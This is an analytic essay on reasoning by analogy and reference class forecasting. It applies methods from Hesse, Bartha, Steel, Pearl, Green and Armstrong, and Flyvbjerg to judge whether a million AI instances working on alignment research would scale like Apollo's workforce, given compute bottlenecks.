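In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed reading a comparison between two cases in two directions. Each case is a column, and matching features share a row. Horizontal relations are the similarities across a row. Vertical relations link the features in a column to each other and to that case's outcome.

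| Apollo | A million instances on alignment research |
|---|---|
| Workers | Instances |
| Test stands and launch sites | Computers that run experiments |
| Tests and flights that exposed faults | Experiments that expose faults in models |
| Moon landing | Models that pursue the aims their developers intend |

May's two lists record only horizontal relations. An argument from analogy relies on the vertical ones, because it assumes that a link found in the source column also holds in the target column.

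Hesse set three conditions for a scientific analogy. The cases must share observable features, those features must be causally linked to the outcome in the source case, and the target must not be known to lack an essential property or causal link of the source. For example, scientists once developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, that comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

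The causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its sulfurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that pointed metal would also attract lightning and proposed an experiment. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, only that they went together. A planner with records of hundreds of research surges could argue similarly from a strong correlation between workforce and results. Apollo alone provides no correlation, so a planner who relies only on Apollo needs a causal account.

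The psychologist Dedre Gentner holds that shared relations make an analogy good. Her theory of structure mapping, published in 1983, describes how people match things that play the same role in two cases, even when the things look nothing alike. People prefer to match whole systems of relations, connected by cause or mathematics, over isolated features, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that comparing cases this way also makes differences between things that play the same role stand out. Test stands and computers play the same role because workers use both to find out whether their ideas work. The earlier table's row for physical construction recorded that alignment researchers build no rockets but omitted that they need equipment too.

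Without help, people tend to pick analogies by surface likeness. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case with an analogy. The scenario they received had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent recalled and used the film, compared with only 30 percent when it didn't. Apollo and a million AI instances look alike on the surface because both involve huge workforces and ambitious technical goals. That may be why planners think of Apollo before an obscure program whose researchers had to queue for one laboratory.

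A close structural match can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more than ancient Mars. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. Anyone making such a comparison has to know whether a shared feature helps or hinders the outcome.

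The philosopher Paul Bartha's articulation model (2010) starts from the vertical relations, which connect a case's features to its outcome, because they determine which differences between cases are critical. The model has two requirements. Prior association requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome. Potential for generalization requires that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no known critical difference to prevent it.

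Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, and by analogy the cube might have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. We can test the analogy by writing out a proof for the rectangle and seeing what it depends on, whereas counting similarities between rectangles and boxes doesn't help. One proof needs only the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. In a rectangle, the numbers are the two side lengths. In a box with sides a, b and c, they are the areas of three faces, ab, bc and ca, whose sum is fixed and whose product is the square of the volume. The same fact therefore shows that the cube has the largest volume, so the difference between two and three dimensions doesn't matter here.

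The test claim has trouble with prior association because Apollo, a single program of one size, cannot show how the amount a workforce achieves depends on its size. Apollo's history does connect a large workforce with the landing, since people designed the rocket, tested it and fixed what failed. That connection supports only the modest conclusion that a very large workforce can reach a hard technical goal. Whether a critical difference blocks this conclusion from carrying over depends on what happens inside the target case.

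### Steel's process tracing

It is hard to find out in advance which differences change the outcome, because of a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Biologists test chemicals on rats because they cannot ethically test them on people. To justify the inference, they must know that the chemical works in people much as it does in rats, but if they knew that, they would not need the rats. A planner would face the same problem if the only way to be sure that AI instances resemble Apollo's workers were to run a million of them, because by then the planner would have nothing more to learn from Apollo.

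One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over from one case to another unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the two cases, because they then know of no differences.

Steel's own reply is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the source case stage by stage, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by molds, which caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Researchers therefore needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

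Mice, rats and humans were most likely to differ in how they metabolize aflatoxins. All three process the toxins similarly at first, but mice then detoxify them extremely well, while rats and humans do not. Researchers also found a characteristic mutation both in living rats and in human cells grown in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse, without following the whole process from exposure to cancer in a living person.

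The method saves the most work when every effect has to pass through one late stage. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that if a change at the beginning reaches that stage in the target, earlier differences did not stop it, so nobody has to look for them one by one. In AI research, testing may be such a stage, because an idea has little value until someone has run the experiment and checked the result. A planner could ask whether more instances lead to more finished, sound experiments and set aside many of their other peculiarities.

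Khosrowi doubts that this works for predicting something new. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had fallen ill, so there were data to compare. Policy makers often want to predict the effect of a program in a place where nobody has tried it. Free bed nets reduce malaria where people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing. Until somebody hands out nets, statistics from the new place cannot show which will happen. Khosrowi suggests asking people who know the place what they would do with a net, but warns that they may misjudge their own behavior or have reasons to mislead, so their answers give partial support at best. A planner considering a million AI instances is in a similar position, and can ask AI researchers.

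### Marking differences on a causal diagram

Steel's method helps decide whether a cause has an effect in the target. In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim ask when one can also calculate the size of the effect, given that the two settings differ. They call an effect transportable if experiments in the source setting and observations in the target are enough to compute it.

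In their simplest example, researchers run a randomized trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

```
S → Z (age)
Z (age) → X (treatment)
Z (age) → Y (outcome)
X (treatment) → Y (outcome)
```

Older people seek treatment more often, and age affects the outcome directly. S stands for whatever makes the two cities differ, and its arrow marks the place where they do. It points only to age. The missing arrow from S to the outcome is an assumption, that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If that is right, the effect in New York is

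P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

The star marks New York, and do(x) means that researchers set the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The formula takes the result for each age group in the Los Angeles trial, weights it by that group's share of New York's population, and adds the weighted results. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 50 and by 20 points in everyone else. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average gain there is 13 points. If 40 percent of people in New York are under 50, the average gain there is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 points.

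A difference in the data does not always require an adjustment. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and the skills have no effect on the treatment or the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers learn languages more quickly and the two cities have the same mix of ages, but it needs adjusting if the difference in skills reflects a difference in age. The two situations can produce identical statistics, so the researchers can't tell them apart without knowing what causes the difference in skills.

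Drawing an arrow from S to every variable means assuming that the two settings may share no mechanism, in which case no finding from one can be applied to the other. The planner must still judge where rocketry and alignment research differ, but drawing the diagram requires stating that judgment one arrow at a time.

### Equipment per worker

Apollo's budget grew along with its workforce, so NASA and its contractors could buy test stands and build launch sites as they hired. AI instances have to share a limited stock of computing power, which they need both to run and to do experiments.

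Going from 30,000 instances to a million multiplies their number by 33. If the company doubles its computing power for experiments in the meantime, each instance has about a seventeenth of what it had before. On a causal diagram this difference sits between cause and outcome, unlike age, because adding workers changes the equipment each one has:

```
X (number of workers) → Z (equipment per worker) → Y (results)
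X (number of workers) → Y (results)
S → Z (equipment per worker)
```

For this diagram the formula becomes

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | do(x)).

The last term is the equipment per instance that the company would have with x instances, which it can calculate from its plans for buying computers. The other term is what a workforce of a given size would have achieved at each level of equipment, and it has to come from Apollo. Nobody ran Apollo with a seventeenth of the test stands per engineer, so there is no data for that case. Even this approach assumes that workers and equipment produce results in the same way in both fields, which favors the test claim.

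Since Apollo doesn't provide the number, a planner can turn to the kind of expert testimony Khosrowi recommends. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked these researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, for 30 × 30 = 900 times as much research labor. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing only at its recent rate, and the company would have separate computers to run the copies.

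The interviewers first asked each researcher how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, then asked about AI progress as a whole. The table gives the estimates for ten years' worth of progress. Two researchers gave no ten-year figure, so the table gives their estimates for the period they did discuss.

| Researcher | Normal time for the progress | Time in the scenario | Speed-up |
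|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarizes the range as a 2- to 20-fold increase in pace. An increase proportional to research labor would have been 900-fold. If each doubling of research labor raises the pace by the same percentage, that percentage is between 7 and 36. Redwood Research's guess of about 35 percent is near the top of that range.

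Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said that researchers already had to wait for computers to run their experiments. They disagreed about how much abundant labor could reduce this delay. The first researcher thought that eliminating all bugs would speed up experiments by 30 percent, whereas the third expected a two- to fivefold gain from that and a tenfold gain from running experiments at smaller scales. Small experiments use little computing time and are limited mostly by how long the code takes to write, and AI instances could write it. But some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3.

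The individual numbers deserve little weight because five people are a very small sample. Forethought found them through its own professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews are also more than two and a half years old, and none of the five had seen tens of thousands of agents at work. It matters more that even the most optimistic of them expected less than a fortieth of a proportional result.

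The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a mathematical reason for such a large shortfall. His model divides research into tasks and makes the rate of progress depend on an average of the output of all of them:

rate of progress ∝ [average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ).

The parameter θ (theta) sets how much a slow task holds back the rest. If θ is 1, overall productivity is the ordinary average across tasks, so one very productive task can make up for the others. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which slow tasks dominate. Making one of two equally important tasks infinitely productive then only doubles overall productivity. As θ falls further, overall productivity gets closer to that of the slowest task.

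Amdahl's law, the rule about speeding up part of a job, is the case where θ is −1. Suppose that 90 percent of the work runs 100 times faster and the remaining 10 percent, waiting for experiments to run, does not speed up at all. The whole then goes

1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 9.2 times faster.

Making the fast part 1,000 times faster raises this only to 9.9.

That calculation keeps the amount of equipment fixed. Jones instead assumes a fixed research budget that a company can move between inputs. If 90 percent of spending starts in the part that becomes 100 times more productive, his formula gives a speed-up of about 28 times. This is because the company moves money into the slow part until that part takes just over half the budget. The increase from 9 to 28 comes from being able to buy more equipment. It shrinks if computers are in short supply, or if an experiment takes weeks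 no matter how many computers are available.

Jones also considers Amodei's picture of millions of brilliant AI instances. He assumes that machines initially take a third of research spending and do half of the tasks, and again sets θ at −1. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, progress would be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225 times. The share of the work that AI can do therefore matters more than how many instances there are or how clever they are.

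Researchers disagree about how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones and a coauthor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1, but they compared the people on research teams, not the equipment. Jones also argues from experience that economics has not sped up to match computers, which can now do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. For AI research itself, Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labor can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Labor replaces it easily in their main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, so extra labor there achieves little without extra computers. Both results are tentative because data on wages and research computing are limited.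 The evidence was still mixed in September 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Whitfill and Wu's two models suggest that whether many AI instances would help alignment research depends on the kind of work. One of Forethought's researchers said that fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further training, uses little computing power and is limited more by a shortage of talent. A great many instances could be useful for that work. But if certain kinds of deception appear only in the largest models, the experiments to detect them will need the same scarce computers as other AI research.

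The stock of computers can also grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly increase their share over the next few years. After that, continued growth would require an economic transformation. One interviewed researcher expected AI companies to put some of their agents to work earning money for more computers. Steel discusses a similar complication, in which an intervention changes the system it acts on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed two rice crops a year, and at first even the poorest villagers gained. Then landowners needed to harvest faster and rented machines to replace the field workers. A million instances might likewise change the supply of computers, which would make a diagram drawn beforehand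 out of date.

### Striking rows from the list

These methods suggest a short procedure for anyone with a long list of differences:

1. Choose one conclusion to test. Reaching a goal and getting results in proportion to the workforce need separate lists.
2. Write out the steps that led to that outcome in the source case.
3. For each row, name the step that it would change in the target. If there is none, strike the row.
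4. If several rows act on the same later step, merge them and compare the two cases at that step.
5. Make a rough estimate of how much each remaining row could change the result, and strike those too small to affect the decision. Keep any row that nobody can estimate.

For proportional results, the steps begin with a workforce already in place, so a planner can strike money, urgency, pace of growth and onboarding, which mostly affect how a program assembles its workforce. The planner can also strike headcount, because it is the quantity being varied. Physical construction becomes equipment per worker. Ease of checking and review capacity both affect how someone decides whether a result is sound, so they become one row. This reduces the original twelve differences to six: equipment, checking, the goal, similarity among workers, learning on the job, and trust.

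A planner testing whether a large workforce can reach a hard goal at all would have to put money and urgency back into the comparison. Apollo needed both for years after its workforce peaked.

### The verdict on the test claim

The expectation that results will grow in proportion to the workforce fails both of Bartha's requirements. Apollo's record shows no link between the size of a workforce and the amount it achieves, and even if it did, equipment per worker is a critical difference that would keep the link from applying to AI research. Suppose that a tenth of alignment research is waiting for experiments on a fixed stock of computers, and that instances could divide the rest perfectly. Going from 30,000 instances to a million would produce results about 8 times as fast, rather than 33 times. If waiting took up three tenths of the work, results would come about 3 times as fast.

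A company that increased both its instances and its computing power for experiments 33-fold would remove this obstacle. It would still have to deal with the differences in five rows, and Apollo would still provide no evidence that progress is proportional to the size of the workforce. The modest conclusion that a huge workforce can reach a hard goal still holds for alignment research that needs few large experiments and has results that people can check.

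## Scoring several analogies to produce a forecast

A planner who knows which differences between Apollo and AI research matter is still relying on one past case. Another case might support the opposite forecast, but Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that forecasters stop searching once they find an analogy that supports what they already expect.

The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, a British oil port that officials considered the most comparable. Stewart and Leschine, who studied the decision, pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. One accident doesn't show how dangerous Eastport would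 have been, but comparing it with a few ports that had longer records would have given officials a better idea of the risk.

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a procedure called structured analogies to make people consider several past cases. Experts supply and score the cases, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a forecast.

### The five steps

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes if that is feasible.
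2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. For each analogy, the expert lists similarities and differences, rates the overall similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome of the target that is closest to what happened in the past case.
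5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule chosen beforehand.

In the fourth step, the expert makes lists like Neustadt and May's and must also turn them into a numerical rating. In their experiment, Green and Armstrong used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogy as the forecast. If two analogies tied, they chose the outcome with the most support among that expert's analogies.

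One of their experts had to forecast how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. The expert's analogies were a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The outcome of the bank takeover resembled a bid succeeding at about the original price, so that became the forecast. The two mergers pointed to other outcomes but did not affect the forecast.

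Green and Armstrong used a rule because they thought experts knew useful things about past cases but were unreliable at combining a lot of complex information. A rule also lets others repeat the calculation, and fixing it in advance prevents the administrator from choosing a rule that gives the answer they want.

To test this, they also asked the experts for their own forecasts after the scoring. The experts were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rule. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted his or her own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Twenty-two cases are few, but they suggest that some experts disregarded useful evidence they had gathered.

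Confidence is a poor guide to which experts to believe. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), which announces a companion study of unaided forecasts, reports that confident experts were right 28 percent of the time and less confident ones 41 percent of the time.

### The experiment with eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes, and emailed them to specialists in conflict, forecasting and related subjects. If a conflict had already happened and they thought specialists might know the result, they disguised it, and they discarded answers from any who recognized it anyway. Some specialists simply chose the outcome they expected, and others used structured analogies.

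| Conflict | Possible outcomes | Unaided forecasts correct | Structured analogies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telephone company takeover | 4 | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 6 | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes demanding a share of revenue | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Employee contesting a downgraded job | 4 | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer considering new plants | 3 | 36% | 38% |
| New way of selling appliances | 3 | 38% | 50% |
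| Two countries disputing water | 3 | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 3 | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | | **32%** | **46%** |

Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. The 106 unaided forecasts were only slightly more accurate. The 97 forecasts from structured analogies were more accurate than the unaided ones in seven of the eight conflicts.

The rule was right for 56 percent of forecasts by experts who could think of at least two analogies, compared with 38 percent by experts who had only one. Accuracy rose to 60 percent when experts with at least two analogies also had direct experience of the closest one, though this figure is based on just 23 forecasts. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, so knowing particular past cases well seems to have mattered more than a long career.

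The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, because they thought this unnecessary when recruiting people for their expertise. Structured analogies took more work, and the experts willing to do it may have been more diligent. Forty-four of the unaided forecasts came from experts who had received the structured questionnaire but could think of no analogies. These experts did slightly better than the other unaided experts, so including them did not make the unaided group look worse. But moving them left the structured group with only experts who could recall a relevant case, and those experts may have understood the conflict better to begin with.

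Eight conflicts are also very few. Green and Armstrong tested whether the average gain could be due to chance by considering every way of giving the eight differences plus or minus signs. There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and 11 of them produce an average gain at least as large as the real one, so

p = 11 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.04.

This is a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions doubles the p-value to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the gain came from two conflicts, the athletes and the water dispute. In the other six, structured analogies were ahead by less than 5 percentage points on average.

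Another method did better on conflicts. Green had students play the opposing parties and used their decisions as forecasts. According to INFORMS, this reduced error by 47 percent. Random guesses were wrong 72 percent of the time, so role-play was right about 62 percent of the time. Role-play is little use for the test claim, because students cannot find out whether an experiment will work by acting it out.

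### Tests in other fields

Planners often need to know how large an effect will be, which is harder than choosing from a short list. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested forecasts of this kind on two policies in a European Union country. One subsidized laptops for university students, and the other offered parents free training in internet safety. Experts forecast quantities such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop.

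Twenty experts made unaided forecasts. Another twenty recalled and rated analogies first, then made the forecasts themselves instead of using a rule. The analogies group had an average error of 87 percent of the true value, compared with 95 percent for the unaided group, but it did worse on two of the five questions. For example, 15 percent of eligible parents took up a subsidized internet connection, and the analogies group's forecasts were off by an average of nearly 29 percentage points. Experts in this group recalled only about one analogy each, so they rarely had the several cases that had helped in the conflict experiment.

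Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested the same simplified version on a disguised European space mission in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. Of these tests, theirs is the closest to Apollo. Business students predicted what share of its scientific objectives the mission achieved, choosing from five ranges. Unaided students were right 22.6 percent of the time, which corresponds to 12 of 53 answers, and students using analogies were right 27.3 percent of the time, or 12 of 44. The rate was higher with analogies only because that group gave fewer answers.

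Discussion helped much more in both tests. In the policy test, a group of five experts who compared their analogies over dinner had an average error of 43 percent. In the space mission test, groups of students were right 57.1 percent of the time, which matches four groups out of seven. But the policy test had only one such group, whose members were all highly experienced, and the students had considered the mission twice before discussing it. Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration, although only 22 of their forecasts came from experts who had worked with others.

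Using an analogy without scoring it seems to help very little. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Once they accounted for the other patterns, using analogies had almost no link to accuracy. For single forecasts, the link between extreme confidence and worse accuracy was more than twenty times as strong. However, the patterns overlap, and even statistical reasoning had almost no separate link to accuracy in that calculation.

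AI forecasters did not gain much from unscored analogies either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four AI models and 100 questions. A prompt to reason by analogy lowered the models' average squared error by 0.002, from roughly 0.2, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These were 2024 models, so current ones might respond differently.

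AI may be more useful for finding past cases than for judging them. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* compared 199 people with eight AI models on two business problems, using two past cases that each had a different underlying structure. After a hint that an analogy might help, people found 20 to 40 percent of the valid matches, and 70 to 75 percent of the matches they made were right. The AI models found nearly all the valid matches but also made false ones that sounded convincing. A planner could ask AI models for a long list of past research programs and have people rate them. This division of labor may not remain the best one, because when given a hint, the models designed for step-by-step reasoning avoided false matches almost as well as people did.

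### Four analogies for a million instances

Suppose a company puts a million AI instances on alignment research and wants to know what it will have achieved after five years. An administrator might list three possible outcomes:

- **Goal reached:** outside experts agree that the company's models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend.
- **Partial results:** the company has useful new methods, but experts do not agree that the problem is solved.
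- **Little gain:** the company has found hardly anything that a much smaller workforce would have missed.

The table shows how one expert might fill in the questionnaire. The ratings are illustrative.

| Past case | Main likeness | Main difference | Similarity (0–10) | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Huge workforce within a few years | Everyone could see whether it had succeeded | 6 | Goal reached |
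| US campaign against cancer, from 1971 | Broad research problem with no single solution | Trials on patients take years | 6 | Partial results |
| Manhattan Project | Very rapid growth | Most workers built or ran plants | 5 | Goal reached |
| Human Genome Project | Much of the work was analyzing data | Laboratories could divide up the genome | 4 | Goal reached |

Apollo and the cancer campaign tie for the highest rating, 6. Three of the four cases reached their goals, so under Green and Armstrong's rule for ties, the forecast is that the company will reach its goal too. If the expert raises the rating for the cancer campaign from 6 to 7, the forecast changes to partial results. The expert could easily make that change after a conversation with a cancer researcher.

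A similarity-weighted average uses all four cases. Each outcome receives a share equal to the ratings of the cases that support it, divided by the total of all the ratings:

share for "goal reached" = (6 + 5 + 4) ÷ (6 + 6 + 5 + 4) = 15 ÷ 21 ≈ 71 percent.

Raising the cancer campaign to 7 lowers this to 15 ÷ 22, or about 68 percent. The average is much more stable than the top-rated case, but not necessarily more accurate. Green and Armstrong combined all 210 of their experts' analogies in four ways, three of which used the similarity ratings. These were right 39 or 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the top-rated case. With only eight conflicts, a gap of 6 or 7 points is weak evidence against averaging, but it gives no reason to prefer averaging.

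The 71 percent is also not a measured probability of success. It rests on the assumption that a case rated 6 deserves one and a half times the weight of a case rated 4, and it depends heavily on which cases the expert remembers. Adding two failed programs with ratings of 5 would reduce the share to 15 ÷ 31, or 48 percent, a much larger change than adjusting any one rating by a point would cause. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found, in a test on private-equity investments, that a reference class, a wider set of similar past cases, worked better than a few familiar analogies. Assembling such a set fairly requires a separate method.

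The ratings would be more useful if experts judged only the features that affect the outcome. Green and Armstrong asked for overall similarity, so an expert could give Apollo a high score just because its workforce was large. To forecast whether an effort will reach its goal, a planner could first strike out the irrelevant features and then have experts rate each case on the rest. The cancer campaign might then score higher than Apollo, because alignment, like cancer research, has no single event that would prove success.

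Finding the right experts would be difficult too. The 60 percent accuracy in the conflict experiment came from people with direct experience of their closest analogy. An engineer who was 25 when Apollo's workforce peaked in 1965 would be about 86 now. Veterans of the Human Genome Project are easier to find, but that project has the lowest rating in this example.

### The verdict on the test claim

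Structured analogies do not reliably predict whether a million instances could reach a hard goal in alignment, because a one-point change in a rating reverses the forecast. A company that uses the method should move each rating up and down by a point and report whether the result changes. It should also get ratings from at least five experts who have not seen one another's answers, and have some of them look specifically for programs that failed.

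For the claim that results will be proportional to the workforce, the method fails earlier, at the step where experts match outcomes. The records of Apollo and the other three programs cannot show whether results were proportional, so experts have no outcome to match. In their experiment, Green and Armstrong counted an expert without a usable analogy as unaided, and a planner assessing this claim would be in the same position.

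Even with better cases, the accuracy figures would not apply here. The 46 percent is the accuracy of choosing among listed outcomes of human conflicts, not of estimating how much more a larger workforce would achieve. When Nikolopoulos and his coauthors asked for quantities, the forecasts made with analogies were off by 87 percent on average. A weighted average of past results also falls between the lowest and the highest of them, so it cannot predict an effect larger or smaller than any on record. Such an effect is a real possibility with a workforce bigger than Apollo's.

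## Choosing the class of past cases

In the illustrative forecast from four analogies, adding two failed programs lowered the chance of success from 71 to 48 percent, so a planner needs a fair way to decide which past cases to count. A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. Taking the outside view means forecasting from those outcomes rather than from the details of the new case.

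### Kahneman's curriculum project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the textbook. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had met every Friday for about a year and written a couple of chapters when he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

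Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was about as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

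The first estimates were an example of what Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the inside view. The team had based them on its plan and its progress so far, but the early chapters were the easy ones, and the plan left no time for divorces, illnesses or trouble with the bureaucracy. Nobody could have predicted those particular events, but the other teams had presumably run into similar ones, so their completion times already included such delays.

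Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. But he asked a good question, because it covered teams at the same stage as his own, including those that later gave up. A planner considering a million AI instances should likewise ask about research programs as they were when their sponsors decided to expand them, before anyone knew how they would end.

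The class of past cases provides only a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start with the average for women in the city, and guess higher on hearing that her son is the center of his school basketball team. A forecaster considering a million AI instances would likewise adjust for the ways they differ from the past cases that change the outcome, such as equipment per worker.

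### Flyvbjerg's procedure and its record

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.
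2. Work out from reliable data how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The British government adopted the procedure for transport projects. Flyvbjerg's class for roads contained 172 completed projects, and 80 percent of them finished no more than 32 percent over budget. A sponsor willing to accept a one-in-five risk of an overrun therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. For rail, the sponsor adds 57 percent.

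A five-step version in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also uses the planner's own estimate, but moves it toward the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average).

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. Suppose that similar projects cost $7 billion on average, the planner expects $4 billion, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. If r is 0, the corrected estimate is simply the $7 billion average. Nobody has kept a record of how well planners forecast the results of research surges, so r should probably be low for forecasts about a million AI instances, and the corrected forecast will depend almost entirely on the class of past cases.

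The best evidence for the procedure comes from British construction. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) found that the average overrun on large projects fell from 38 percent to 5 percent after the government required the procedure. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12 percent, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the procedure, missed it by 17 percent.

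Larger budgets could account for nearly all of that fall. A road that costs £138 million is 38 percent over a budget of £100 million but only about 5 percent over a budget of £132 million. The fall means that Britain's budgets came closer to the real costs, not that it built anything more cheaply. The procedure is meant to make budgets more accurate, but Park also reports a worry that managers will spend a generous budget just because they have it.

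*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, with exceptions. In chemical engineering, the method worked for large projects of the same kind but not for a variety of smaller ones. For hydroelectric dams, it would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method beat two common alternatives at forecasting both cost and time. According to the review, this comparison used data from a single construction project, and the advantage depended on choosing past projects that were similar enough.

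Nearly all of this evidence concerns the cost and duration of projects that many people have carried out before. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that choosing a class is harder when the technology is unfamiliar. Both warnings apply to a million AI instances, but they don't justify ignoring the record. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), planners habitually see their projects as more unique than they are, and managers who do so perform significantly worse than others.

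### The reference class problem

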